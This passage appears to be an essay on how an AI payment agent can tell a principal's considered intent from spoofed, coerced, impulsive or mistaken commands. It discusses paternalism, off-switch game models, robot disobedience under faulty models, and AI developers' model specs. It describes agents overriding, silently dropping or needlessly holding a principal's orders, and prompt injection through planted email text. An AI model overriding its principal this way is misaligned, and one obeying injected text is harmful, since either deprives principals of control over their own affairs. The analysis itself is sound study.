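# Telling considered instructions from coerced, impulsive and spoofed ones

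## How a command can differ from what a person wants on reflection

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions for someone, such as paying bills, deleting files or sending messages. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for and takes instructions from. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, takes the word from principal–agent theory and adds that the agent remains answerable to the principal for its actions. Getting most instructions wrong does little harm, but a high-stakes instruction has large effects that are hard to undo. An agent can carry one out flawlessly even though the principal never sent it, sent it under threat, or would take it back by the next morning.

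Suppose an agent has access to a savings account. At 2 a.m. it receives a message from the account holder's phone telling it to send all £40,000 to a new account immediately. At least six different situations could have led to this message.

| The command is | What lies behind the message | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | The principal is abroad, where it is mid-morning, and is paying the deposit on a house | Prompt payment |
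| Spoofed | A thief has her phone, or someone planted text in an email so that the agent would read it as an instruction (prompt injection) | Confirmation over an independent channel, one agreed beforehand that the thief does not control |
| Coerced | Someone in the room is threatening her | A secret way to signal danger, and outside help |
| Deceived | A caller posing as her bank has told her that her savings are at risk | The truth about who owns the new account |
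| Impulsive | She is drunk, or furious after a quarrel | Time |
| Mistaken | She meant £400, or another payee | Reading the amount and the name back to her |

These remedies are not interchangeable. A call to the principal's landline exposes a thief, but if she has a robber beside her or trusts the false banker on her other line, she will answer and confirm the payment. Waiting overnight does the drunk principal no harm, but it may lose the house buyer her house, and if a robber is waiting for the money, delay may put the principal's life at risk.

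These failures can also occur together. Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, an essay on how cravings, pain and strong emotions drive decisions, describes con men as experts at rapidly stirring greed or pity. They insist on immediate action, presumably because they know such feelings subside. The victim of a skilled fraud lacks a fact and is also in a passing emotional state, so waiting may help her even if nobody tells her the truth.

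### Considered intent

In all five failures, the command differs from the principal's considered intent, which is what the principal wants when informed, free from threats and given time to think, judged by their own values. "Informed" addresses deceived and mistaken commands, "free from threats" addresses coerced ones, and "time to think" addresses impulsive ones. A spoofed command fails earlier because it doesn't express the principal's wishes at all. "Judged by their own values" excludes the agent's opinion about a sensible use of £40,000. Overriding a voluntary choice for the chooser's own good is paternalism, which needs a separate defence.

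Nobody could meet the definition if it were taken strictly, because nobody can know everything that bears on a large payment or think about it forever. A workable reading requires only that she know the facts that someone could have told her at the time and that would have changed her mind, and that she have enough time for any temporary state to pass.

The word "wants" is harder to repair, because people want things that they wish they did not want. Harry Frankfurt based his 1971 account of free will on this. As Pomona College teaches his definitions, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. It is a second-order volition if the person also wants that first-order desire to move them to act. Frankfurt gives the example of a doctor who treats addicts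 and would like to feel their craving in order to understand it, but has no wish to take the drug. The doctor has the second-order desire without the volition. MIT teaches the difference with the example of a man who likes the idea of wanting to give all his money away but thinks it would be terrible if he did.

Frankfurt describes three kinds of addict. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving; when he does, he can say that the force moving him is not his own. The wanton addict has no second-order volitions and has never asked himself which desire he wants to act on. The willing addict would take the drug whatever he thought about it, but he is delighted with his condition, and Frankfurt holds that he takes it of his own free will. The same differences could exist among three gamblers who each send £40,000 to a betting site at 2 a.m. The payment clearly goes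 against the considered intent of the gambler who wants to resist the urge, but not that of the gambler who is glad of it, however strong it is. The wanton gambler's intent is harder to judge, because the only guide is what he would choose once the urge had gone.

Pomona College also asks its students why we should stop at second-order desires, when a person can have views about those too, and whether a second-order desire is always what the person really wants. A woman whose parents taught her that spending on herself is shameful may wish she didn't want to buy a house, even if that desire is sound. Frankfurt seems to have recognized the difficulty. Scanlon, rereading twenty-five years of Frankfurt's articles, finds that Frankfurt moves towards asking which of these higher-order attitudes a person identifies with wholeheartedly. So if a principal once told her agent "don't let me gamble",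 that is good but not conclusive evidence of her considered intent.

### Threats and the baseline

The principal with a robber beside her may be thinking clearly, so impaired thinking doesn't explain what is wrong with her command. Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion" set the terms in which philosophers still discuss this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, it lists conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for coercion. In the 2 a.m. case, the robber aims to stop the principal from keeping her savings. He tells her that if she keeps them, he will bring about a consequence that makes keeping them worse for her than paying. She finds this threat credible and pays, partly to make the consequence less likely.

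Whether a proposal is a threat then depends on what "worse" is compared with, and the baseline is how things would stand without the proposal. "Pay or I hurt you" and "pay or you get no holiday" have the same form, but only the first is a threat. People who keep their money normally come to no harm, so the robber is making a threat, but people who don't pay for a holiday normally don't get one, so the travel agent is only making an offer.

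Nozick described his baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which he saw could mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his test case, a slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to spare him one beating if he does A. This is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and the second answer is surely right. When the two baselines diverge, Nozick used whichever one the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer, in a 1987 book, always used a moral baseline. On his account, a person makes a threat if he proposes to leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, typically by violating her rights, and the threat coerces only if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener, in *Coercion*, illustrates this last condition by noting that a threat to trample someone's flowers does not entitle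 the victim to kill, whereas a threat to cut off the victim's arm may entitle him to damage a car.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal for software that learns what is normal from an account's history. Suppose a husband empties his wife's account every payday, then offers to leave her wages alone this month if she sends him her savings. Compared with past months, she is better off accepting. An agent that treats past transfers to him as a sign of safety has learned to accept the abuse as normal, and the transaction record doesn't show what he was entitled to take.

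Some views of coercion reject moral baselines. On these views, as Kiener describes them, a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces just as the robber's demand does, which seems a fair description of the gunman's predicament. But the agent only has to decide whether the pressure cancels the principal's consent, and defenders of these views often concede that this takes some judgement of value. If a tax office lawfully threatens to seize the principal's car and she tells the agent to pay the bill, her instruction stands.

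Frankfurt defined coercion much more narrowly than Nozick or Wertheimer. In his account, which the ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) summarises, a man who hands over his wallet because that is the reasonable thing to do has made a choice and remains responsible for it. He is coerced only if he acts from a motive that he cannot control and would prefer not to be moved by. Few philosophers have accepted this requirement, and the designer of an agent should not either, since most robberies would then count as voluntary payments. But Frankfurt noticed that a person can want to comply with a threat, which the definition of considered intent can hide. A principal with a robber beside her does want the money to go, although she would not want this without the threat. Her command rightly fails to meet the definition, but an agent that simply refused it would defeat her wishes in the situation she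 is actually in, and might get her hurt.

### Calm and aroused states

Psychologists can test how far a passing state, such as one behind an impulsive command, changes what people want and whether they know it. Loewenstein calls hunger, pain, craving, anger and fear "visceral factors". Each feels good or bad in itself, usually bad, and changes how much a person values other things. As the state intensifies, attention narrows to whatever would relieve it, to the present and to oneself. Loewenstein proposes that a current state has a disproportionate effect on behaviour, and that people give too little weight to states they will be in later, have been in before or see in others.

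In a 1984 study, Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. A majority said they would rather avoid it, but most of them changed their minds once labour began and they were in pain. None changed their minds before labour, which is evidence against the idea that its approach alone caused the reversal. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds.

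A later experiment measured this gap in dollars. Loewenstein's group worked with 13 abstinent heroin addicts who were taking buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. The participants chose between cash and an extra dose that they would receive five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) reports that they valued that future dose at a median of $35 just after a regular dose and $60 when craving. When the extra dose was immediate, craving participants valued it at $75. The sample was small, but the $35 and $60 valuations were for the same drug on the same date, and only the participants' present state differed. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* cites similar results for smokers, for thirst and for embarrassing public performances.

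People also make the opposite error. In an aroused state, they underestimate how much the state is driving them, so they expect their present wants to last longer than they will. The principal who gives away her savings at 2 a.m. to keep them from her brother expects to be just as angry in the spring. Experience does not seem to correct either error. "It just seems we don't learn about this," Loewenstein said in Social Science Space's *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect* (2022).

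The evidence is against always letting the calm self overrule the aroused one. In the childbirth and buprenorphine studies, the calm people forecast badly. A woman in labour knows something about the pain that she did not know, or had forgotten, when she stated her preference. The definition asks what she would want if she knew the pain and also had time to reflect, but here she is better informed when she has less time to reflect. For the savings account, the calm view will usually be the better guide, because someone in a rage at 2 a.m. has rarely learned much about money. That is a judgement about this sort of case, and it should not become a rule that earlier instructions beat later ones.

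States such as hunger and craving also don't affect every choice equally. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* reviews experiments on whether people become more impatient when they go without something. In one, Yi and Landes found that 28 smokers became more impatient about hypothetical money after 24 hours without cigarettes, but not about money they might really receive, though the real-money task also used much shorter delays. *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach* even links hunger to better decisions. These results don't strongly contradict Loewenstein, who expected hunger to have little effect on choices between sums of money that could not buy food. If he is right, an agent has more reason to worry when a payment would serve the principal's craving, such as a gambler's bet, than when the principal merely happens to be hungry or tired.

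### Hard cases

At 1.45 a.m. a seller tells the principal that another buyer is waiting and that she will lose the flat unless her £40,000 arrives tonight. She resents this but tells her agent to pay. The seller does not owe her the flat, so on Wertheimer's account nobody has coerced her. Frankfurt similarly thinks that a merchant who raises his prices is making his customers a worse offer, not coercing them. According to *Coercion*, he makes an exception when the seller has the buyer in his power because she badly needs the thing, cannot readily get it elsewhere and faces an unfair price. An ordinary hard bargain does not meet those conditions, so the agent should pay.

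Whether desperation counts as coercion is more contested. Suppose a mother sends the £40,000 to a clinic because her child will otherwise die. Nobody is threatening her, and Kiener notes that almost all theorists think circumstances alone cannot coerce someone. But suppose instead that a millionaire offers to pay for the treatment if she sleeps with him. Joel Feinberg counts that offer as coercive even though the man did nothing to cause her plight. David Zimmerman would call it coercive only if the man were actively keeping her from something better. Garnett, in *Coercion*, separates two concepts that such arguments tend to conflate, one for a wrong that somebody does and the other for something bad that happens to somebody. The mother who pays the clinic is in a bad situation, but her instruction is still her considered intent, and an agent that blocked it would take away her best option.

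A considered gift can also look rash. Suppose the principal decided two years ago to give her savings to her sister on the day the sister's divorce came through. The news arrives late one evening, and she sends the message at 2 a.m. The agent saw none of her earlier thinking. It sees only an odd hour, a new payee and an emptied account, as it would in a theft.

A sudden decision can also be sound. A principal reads at 1.50 a.m. about an earthquake in the town where she grew up, sends everything she has to a relief fund at 2, and is glad of it for the rest of her life. Her command meets the definition because she would have wanted the same thing given time to think, even though she didn't take that time. Her lasting satisfaction doesn't prove this, however. A fraud victim who never learns the truth never regrets the payment, and a careful investor may bitterly regret a well-considered purchase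 because the shares later halved. A command is impulsive if the principal would withdraw it once her state of mind at the time had passed, judging by the facts available when she gave it.

### What the agent can observe

The agent can judge a command by its wording, its timing, the channel it came through and the account's history, but each is weaker evidence than it seems. Anyone holding the phone can choose the words, and a robber can dictate them to the owner. An unusual hour is as consistent with travel as with theft or drunkenness. The channel identifies a device or login, which helps detect spoofing, but coerced, deceived, impulsive and mistaken commands all come from the real user on their own phone. The account's history can show that a command is unusual, but so are legitimate commands such as buying a house or paying for a child's operation.

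The agent cannot see who else is in the room, know what a caller said ten minutes ago, or directly observe whether the principal is frightened. In a purely theoretical paper, Ferreira treats the principal's condition as something an agent can only estimate and must keep open to correction. If Loewenstein is right, people misjudge aroused states in others as well as in themselves, so handing the message to a calm human clerk would not remove the problem.

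An observation changes the odds between two explanations only to the extent that it is more likely under one than under the other. If a coerced message and a genuine one are equally likely to use these words, arrive at this hour, come from this phone and name this payee, then reading the message, however closely, leaves the odds unchanged. To learn more, the agent has to do something that a thief, a frightened woman and a house buyer would respond to differently, such as asking a question, calling another number or waiting until morning. Each of these would inconvenience a principal who may have meant exactly what she wrote.

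## The case for and against an agent questioning its instructions

Checking an instruction takes some of the principal's time and suggests that she may not mean what she wrote, so it needs a justification. A simple one has three premises: an agent should obey a command because it expresses the principal's will, some commands do not express that will, and a brief check is a small imposition. It seems to follow that checking serves the principal.

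Each premise is true of only some commands. The argument also depends on the check being able to separate commands the principal means from those she does not, and a simple request to confirm often fails to do this.

### Where a command gets its authority

Most people would claim that their orders have some authority beyond the will behind them. If all of it came from that will, an agent could ignore any order that failed to express it. But the owner of a savings account expects her bank to follow her instructions because the account is hers, even when she has barely thought about them. She would be indignant if a clerk asked whether she had reflected enough before buying a boat.

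English law largely supports carrying out a customer's instructions without questioning their wisdom, even when someone has badly deceived the customer. In 2018 Fiona Philipp, the victim of an elaborate fraud, instructed Barclays to send £700,000 from her account to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She later argued that the bank should have recognised the signs of fraud and held the payments back. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023) the UK Supreme Court rejected that argument. It held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's valid payment orders promptly, whether or not the payments are wise. The Court allowed her to pursue only a narrower claim about the bank's efforts to recover the money after the fraud was discovered.

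Earlier courts had required banks to hold back payment in some cases of suspected fraud, but in those cases the order came from somebody acting for the customer, such as a director emptying his company's account. The Supreme Court explained that a company does not authorise its director to steal from it, so a bank with good reason to suspect theft cannot simply treat his order as the company's. Mrs Philipp, however, had authorised her own payments. The Court thus protected the principal, here the bank's customer, against commands she never gave but not against those she gave because of a lie.

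That line makes practical sense, because a bank with a general duty to second-guess its customers would risk being sued whether it paid or refused, and nobody could rely on a payment arriving. An AI agent that doubted every large order would be just as hard to rely on. But the case settles what a bank owes a customer only when they haven't agreed otherwise. Legislatures can change that duty, as they do with laws that let others block a payment, and so can the parties. A principal might tell her agent in advance to question any transfer above £5,000 to someone she has never paid before. When the agent then asks about the £40,000, it is following her instructions and doesn't need a theory about her will to justify the question.

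A prior agreement is the strongest basis for checking an instruction. Without one, the premise about authority is weaker, because the principal's will matters but so does her right to settle her own affairs, even badly. An agent's belief that a command is foolish is not evidence about whether she gave it freely.

### The unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of brief interference in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. A bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the river.

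Mill argued that if the bridge is dangerous but not certain to collapse, only the man himself can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Others may then warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. Sending savings to a thief's "safe account" is like crossing a bridge that is certain to collapse, while putting them into a friend's restaurant is like crossing one that is only dangerous. An agent asked to move the money at 2 a.m. rarely knows which case it faces, but it nearly always has time to warn its principal. The example therefore supports warning her much more strongly than it supports blocking her.

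The exception for excitement seems to cover the impulsive commands that Loewenstein's work describes, but it is hard to know how broadly it should apply. Few people buy a house or leave a marriage calmly. If any strong feeling suspended a person's right to decide, she would lose that right for most of the decisions she cares about.

Joel Feinberg turned the bridge example into a general principle in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism allows interference with a person's dangerous choice only if the choice is substantially involuntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism overrides a voluntary choice for the chooser's own good. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism, and he doubted that the soft kind counted as paternalism at all, since it protects people from things they have not really chosen. An agent that delays the £40,000 to learn whether the principal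 sent the order is practising soft paternalism. If she confirms the order, informed and unthreatened, and the agent still refuses because she will need the money in old age, its refusal is hard paternalism.

Feinberg also held that the riskier a choice is, and the harder its consequences are to reverse, the stronger the evidence of voluntariness others may ask for before they stand aside. This fits ordinary practice, in which a surgeon checks that a patient is sure about an amputation but a shop assistant doesn't check that a customer is sure about a sandwich.

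Medical ethicists have debated a similar idea. *Deciding for Others* (1989), by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, argues that the level of competence a patient needs should rise with the harm that could follow from respecting the patient's choice. In their view, judging competence means balancing people's freedom to run their own lives against the need to protect them, and protection matters more when the possible harm is greater. A patient can therefore be competent to accept a safe, life-saving operation but not to refuse it.

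Mark Wicclair objected in 1991 to requiring more ability of patients when their decisions are more dangerous. He argued that the abilities a decision requires depend on how hard it is to understand and reason about, and that a dangerous decision may be simple. A patient who refuses a transfusion may need to understand only that death is likely without the blood. If the standard rises because the outcome would be bad, whether the patient's decision counts depends partly on the doctor's opinion of the outcome.

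The designer of an agent can resolve most of this dispute by separating the question of what makes a command the principal's own from the question of how sure the agent must be that a particular command is. A command is the principal's own if it reflects her considered intent, and that test can stay the same for £40 and £40,000. The agent can reasonably want better evidence of her intent for the larger sum, because a mistake would cost her more. This keeps the sensible part of Feinberg's rule without holding people who make alarming choices to a higher standard of sanity.

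Wicclair's worry still applies to an agent that demands evidence for large payments but not for large cancellations, because that agent has adopted a view about what the principal should do with her money. Cancelling a payment can also harm her. Suppose she has scheduled her final payment on a house, and at 2 a.m. a message tells the agent to cancel it. If a jealous brother sent the message and the agent obeys, she may lose the house and her deposit, even though cancelling looks cautious because the money stays where it is.

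### Whether there is a settled preference to find

Soft paternalism depends on there being a fact about what the principal really chooses. Some economists deny that there is one, at least for many of the choices in which others are most tempted to interfere.

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Robert Sugden criticises a picture he finds in much behavioural economics, of a rational chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, whose true preferences an adviser can find by stripping away the errors. Sugden sees no reason to believe in this inner chooser. Suppose a diner takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. She has not miscalculated anything, and better reasoning would not tell her which she "really" prefers. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue similarly in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) that a conflict between a person's choices does not alone show which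 choice was the mistake. An adviser who always favours the patient, cool-headed choice over the hasty one is taking a side in the person's conflict with herself.

The childbirth study partly supports them, because when women changed their minds about anaesthesia, neither preference was obviously their true one.

The strength of this objection depends on the kind of command. A thief's message is not the principal's preference under any theory. If the principal is tricked into thinking the new account belongs to her bank, she will want to stop the payment as soon as she learns who owns it, whether she is calm or agitated. A principal who accidentally typed two extra zeros doesn't have conflicting preferences either. The objection is strong for impulsive commands, where the principal knows the facts both when she is furious and when she is rested, but wants different things.

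Even there, the agent does not need to discover which of them is authentic. It can ask again in the morning, remind her of what she wrote, and do what she then decides. This still favours the later answer over the earlier one, which needs justifying. The best justification is that she chose this herself by setting up the delay in advance. Otherwise the agent needs some reason to think that a temporary mood was driving the command. Sometimes she will have no settled answer, and would confirm the gift on Monday, cancel it on Tuesday and confirm it again on Wednesday. The reasonable default is then to carry out the order she gave, since nothing has shown that it was not hers.

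### What asking is worth

A brief check is probably little trouble if the principal has her phone in her hand and can answer in five seconds, but it can lose her the deal if she is on a plane and the seller's deadline expires before she lands. Frequent holds on genuine instructions can also wear out her patience, even when each one is short. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on what it can be expected to prevent, which can be worked out with a simple model.

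*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action without knowing how much good or harm it will do to a human. The robot's only aim is to do what is good for her. It can act at once without consulting her, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which is worth zero. The paper uses this model to study whether machines would let people shut them down, but an agent with a doubtful payment order has the same three options. It can pay, ask or do nothing.

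As a made-up example, suppose that after reading the 2 a.m. message the agent thinks the payment has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the principal and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Paying at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the agent asks first and she always answers correctly, only a good payment goes through, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The difference of 4 is the expected loss that her answer prevents.

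Now suppose she answers wrongly with probability *e*, whether the payment is good or bad. The good payment goes through with probability 1 − *e*, which contributes 6(1 − *e*), and the bad payment goes through with probability *e*, which contributes −4*e*. Asking is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats paying at once if *e* is below 0.4, the agent's own chance of being wrong if it simply pays. So when the possible gain and loss are equal, and asking has no downside of its own, the agent should ask if the principal is less likely to be wrong than the agent is.

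A wrongful high-stakes payment usually does far more harm than a genuine one does good. Suppose a genuine payment is worth 1 to the principal, a wrongful one costs her 40, and the agent is 99% sure that the order is genuine. Paying at once is worth 0.99 − 0.40 = 0.59. Asking her first is worth about 0.92 if she answers wrongly 5% of the time. Asking therefore gains about 0.33, so it is worthwhile unless the harm from inconvenience and delay exceeds a third of the payment's value. By this arithmetic, which underlies Feinberg's sliding standard, even a 1% doubt can justify a question when the loss would be large and permanent. But the agent should not ask if waiting would lose her the house, because that loss would far exceed 0.33.

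For a perfectly rational human, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other options, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. This holds even for a robot that is nearly certain. They then allow for human error. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its best alternative is

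σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ measures how steeply that probability rises as the action becomes better for her. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the robot's expected loss if her interventions were random, and the first is what it gains because they are not. If her answer doesn't depend on whether the action is good for her, the first term is zero and asking cannot help.

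The five failures differ on that condition. Suppose the principal never blocks a good payment, and let *b* be the chance that whoever answers the agent's question approves a bad one. Asking is then worth 6 − 4*b*, and paying at once is worth 2. The values of *b* below are illustrative guesses.

| Why the payment would be bad | *b* | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is wrong, and the agent reads it back | 0.1 | 5.6 |
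| A thief sent it, and the agent calls a number the thief does not control | 0.05 | 5.8 |
| A thief sent it, and the agent replies to the same phone | 1 | 2 |
| The principal is furious, and the agent asks at once | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| A false banker has convinced her | 1 | 2 |
| A robber is standing beside her | 1 | 2 |

When *b* is 1, asking "Are you sure?" has no benefit and adds the trouble of a question. To do better, the agent has to change what it asks, whom it asks or when it asks.

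A robber also gives the human an incentive to lie to the robot, because her safety may depend on a convincing "yes, go ahead". *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) recasts the human's part in the off-switch game as sending a message to the robot, and concludes that she has no incentive to lie. That is reasonable for a robot whose only objective is to satisfy her preferences, but the robber's threat comes from outside the game.

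Hadfield-Menell's group modelled a person who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. In their formula, she allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 10, she would wrongly allow an action worth −1 about 48% of the time, one worth −10 about 27% of the time, and one worth −40 about 2% of the time. This fits someone choosing a phone contract but fits a fraud victim poorly, because a skilled fraudster provokes fear or greed while asking for a large payment. Human judgement is therefore most reliable under the model in the cases where the agent has most reason to doubt it.

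A toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car is an example of a human the machine should not consult. The car has little doubt about what it should do, the toddler has little idea, and it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. This reasoning is sound for toddlers but becomes dangerous when a machine applies it to adults, because the machine would then ignore its principal whenever it is confident and thinks her unreliable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a balance. A robot that is too certain of what the human wants, and knows her to be irrational, has less reason to defer, while one that is too uncertain will defer so often that it is of little use.

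Making the agent doubt everything does not solve the problem. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell's group, the robot served its customers best when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Inflating the uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grew when it had more actions to choose from. The researchers also point out that in their model the human is the robot's only source of information. A real agent often has other sources. If a principal has been deceived into making a payment, checking who owns the receiving account would help her far more than asking her again.

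### Overriding on the strength of a wrong model

An agent can also act on its own estimate of what the principal wants, without asking. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that does this with one that always obeys. In the paper's model, a human gives a series of orders. Each available action has certain features, and the human cares about each feature to a fixed degree that the robot does not know. She usually orders the best action but sometimes makes a mistake. The robot that estimates her wishes works out from her past orders how much she cares about each feature, then takes the action that scores best on that estimate.

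A robot that learns what a person wants from her orders, and can disobey them, never does worse on average than one that always obeys, provided it has the right model of her and reasons perfectly. If she ever makes mistakes, it does better, and only by disobeying. As it learns, it comes to follow her orders only when they are the best ones available. Its eventual advantage is greatest when she is erratic, because it has more errors to correct, but it also learns more slowly from her orders.

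These results depend on the robot having a correct model of the person, so Milli and colleagues tried giving it a wrong one. They simulated ten possible actions with ten features each, and varied how many features the robot took into account. A robot that considered extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. A robot that lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one.

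A payment agent's model normally lacks some relevant features. In the case of the long-planned gift to a newly divorced sister, the model does not include the earlier decision to make the gift. No plausible set of values for the features it does include makes emptying the account the best choice, so the agent will attribute the order to error. It may be very confident of this conclusion, which is wrong because of what the model leaves out.

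Milli's group suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is faulty. The robot obeys for an initial period and records how often its model would have led it to choose the ordered action if that order were its only evidence. A good model should nearly always be able to account for a single order. If the robot's model often cannot, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In their simulation, an initial period of ten orders was enough to prevent much of the loss the faulty model would have caused. The method suits frequent, small decisions such as sorting email, but not rare, serious ones such as emptying a savings account, because the robot would have no earlier orders of that kind on which to test its model.

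"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them "err on the side of obedience". This is good advice for an agent with access to money, but it has two gaps. First, every order in the paper's model comes from the human whose interests are at stake, so the model doesn't cover a thief sending orders from her stolen phone. Second, the robots can't ask questions. The finding therefore counts against an agent that substitutes its own choice for the principal's, but it is little evidence against one that asks her a question and then does as she replies.

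### The agent's values in place of the principal's

New facts can correct an agent's mistaken model of a user. Correction is harder when the agent has mixed its own idea of a sensible life into its estimate of the user's. This can easily happen because nobody can observe considered intent directly. An agent may put an instruction on hold because it believes the user would not want it after thinking about it, or because it believes the user should not want it, and the hold can look exactly the same in both cases.

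Suppose two principals each tell their agent at 2 a.m. to send £5,000 to a new recipient, one to a children's hospital and the other to a small church that most people find odd. If the agent questions only the second gift, it will probably call the payment unusual, which is true by the standards of the text it learned from. But both payments are for the same amount, at the same hour, to a new recipient. The designer can check for this uneven treatment by comparing how often the agent holds payments that differ only in who benefits.

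An agent that can accurately predict which orders its principal will cancel still has reason to ask her before dropping them. Suppose it predicts with 95% accuracy which late-night orders she will cancel by morning. If it silently drops those orders, it takes every one of those decisions away from her and is wrong in one case out of twenty. Neither of them can find out which cases those were, because she never gets to confirm or cancel the orders. If the agent instead holds each order until she answers, she keeps the decision and it learns when it was mistaken.

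An agent can express an opinion by asking a question. If a customer orders a transfer, "Did you mean £40,000, to an account opened last week?" gives her a fact, while "Are you sure this is a wise use of your savings?" is advice, and repeating it three times puts pressure on her. The agent can ask who sent the order, what it will do and whether anything has changed without challenging her values.

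When an agent questions its instructions, its judgment may partly reflect the values of the company that trained the model, which may serve hundreds of millions of people. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues for restraint because training models to choose which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society would put it in the position of judging morality at a very broad level. OpenAI adds that its models can rarely see a user's full situation or intent. A biased model in wide use could hold up the same kind of gift everywhere at once, whereas a bank clerk with the same bias would affect only one branch.

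### What AI developers ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company issued a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values that Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions need to do more than interpret the specific instructions they receive.

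OpenAI's updated Model Spec addresses the tension between obeying and second-guessing, and Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the main passage. OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, to consequences the user has overlooked, or to a chance to think more slowly, which is close to considered intent as defined here. For example, if a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can raise this and help the user reflect. But OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and says the model must not treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. Mowshowitz's blunter summary is that the AI should warn people when they are being idiots, but still let them go ahead.

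This is a mild form of soft paternalism, and it seems about right for impulsive commands. Mowshowitz complains, however, that several different principles would support the same answers in many of the new examples, so they are little help with difficult cases. The angry email is an easy case because the user is present, nobody is threatening her, and a few seconds' pause does no harm. The passage is much less useful to a model dealing with a frightened user who insists that she has thought it over.

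OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two rules, added in September 2025, for models that act in the world. The first is that an agent should act only within a scope the user has agreed to. The second is that it should minimise and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. In the March 2026 account of its approach, OpenAI balances the second rule against finishing the task quickly, so a model need not stop before every irreversible action.

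The Model Spec ranks instructions by their source, in what OpenAI calls a chain of command, and spoofed commands expose a weakness in this structure. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the company's fixed rules come first, followed by its adjustable instructions, then the application developer's, then the user's. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants it. This is a sensible defence against prompt injection, because an order hidden in an email is treated as part of the email. But OpenAI added in the same version that a model may sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority if this fits what the user intends.

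The application labels whatever arrives through the user's side of the conversation as coming from the user, so a thief typing on the principal's unlocked phone gets all of her authority. Mowshowitz finds OpenAI's hierarchy essentially unchanged in the new version, except that the rule on controlling side effects has moved from the top level, which no user can override, to the user level, where an explicit instruction can set it aside. He regrets the change, but reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. That may be true for an honest user, but a thief can now add "don't worry about whether this can be undone" to the order. A designer who builds a payment agent on such a model should make sure that nobody can waive a check through the channel that carried the suspicious command.

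Part of the answer is to put the check outside the conversation. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes something like this for dots, the company's always-on agents, in which users set rules for what an agent may do on its own and a separate check runs before it acts. Questioning is easiest to justify when the user has agreed to it beforehand, and these rules resemble such an agreement, provided that someone with only a stolen phone can't change them.

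Microsoft released a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, THE Journal reported that month in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft requires a model to accept shutdown and to let a task fail rather than get around its rules. Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

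An agent built on these priorities could hold the £40,000 without violating them, because an unfinished payment is an acceptable result. It would still have to know whose control comes first, because a thief with the principal's phone is also a human and can tell it to drop the hold.

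## Choosing which instructions to check

A household's agent may carry out dozens of instructions a week, and a coding agent hundreds in an afternoon. No principal will think carefully about a question on each one, so the designer has to decide in advance which the agent should carry out at once and which it should hold while it checks them.

### The threshold for a hold

Let *p* be the probability that a command does not reflect the principal's considered intent, and *L* the loss if the agent carries out such a command. A check prevents only a share *r* of that loss on average. Let *C* be the loss from a false hold, meaning a hold on a command that was genuine and considered.

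With probability *p* the command is bad and a hold saves *rL*. With probability 1 − *p* it is good and the hold costs *C*. Holding is worthwhile when

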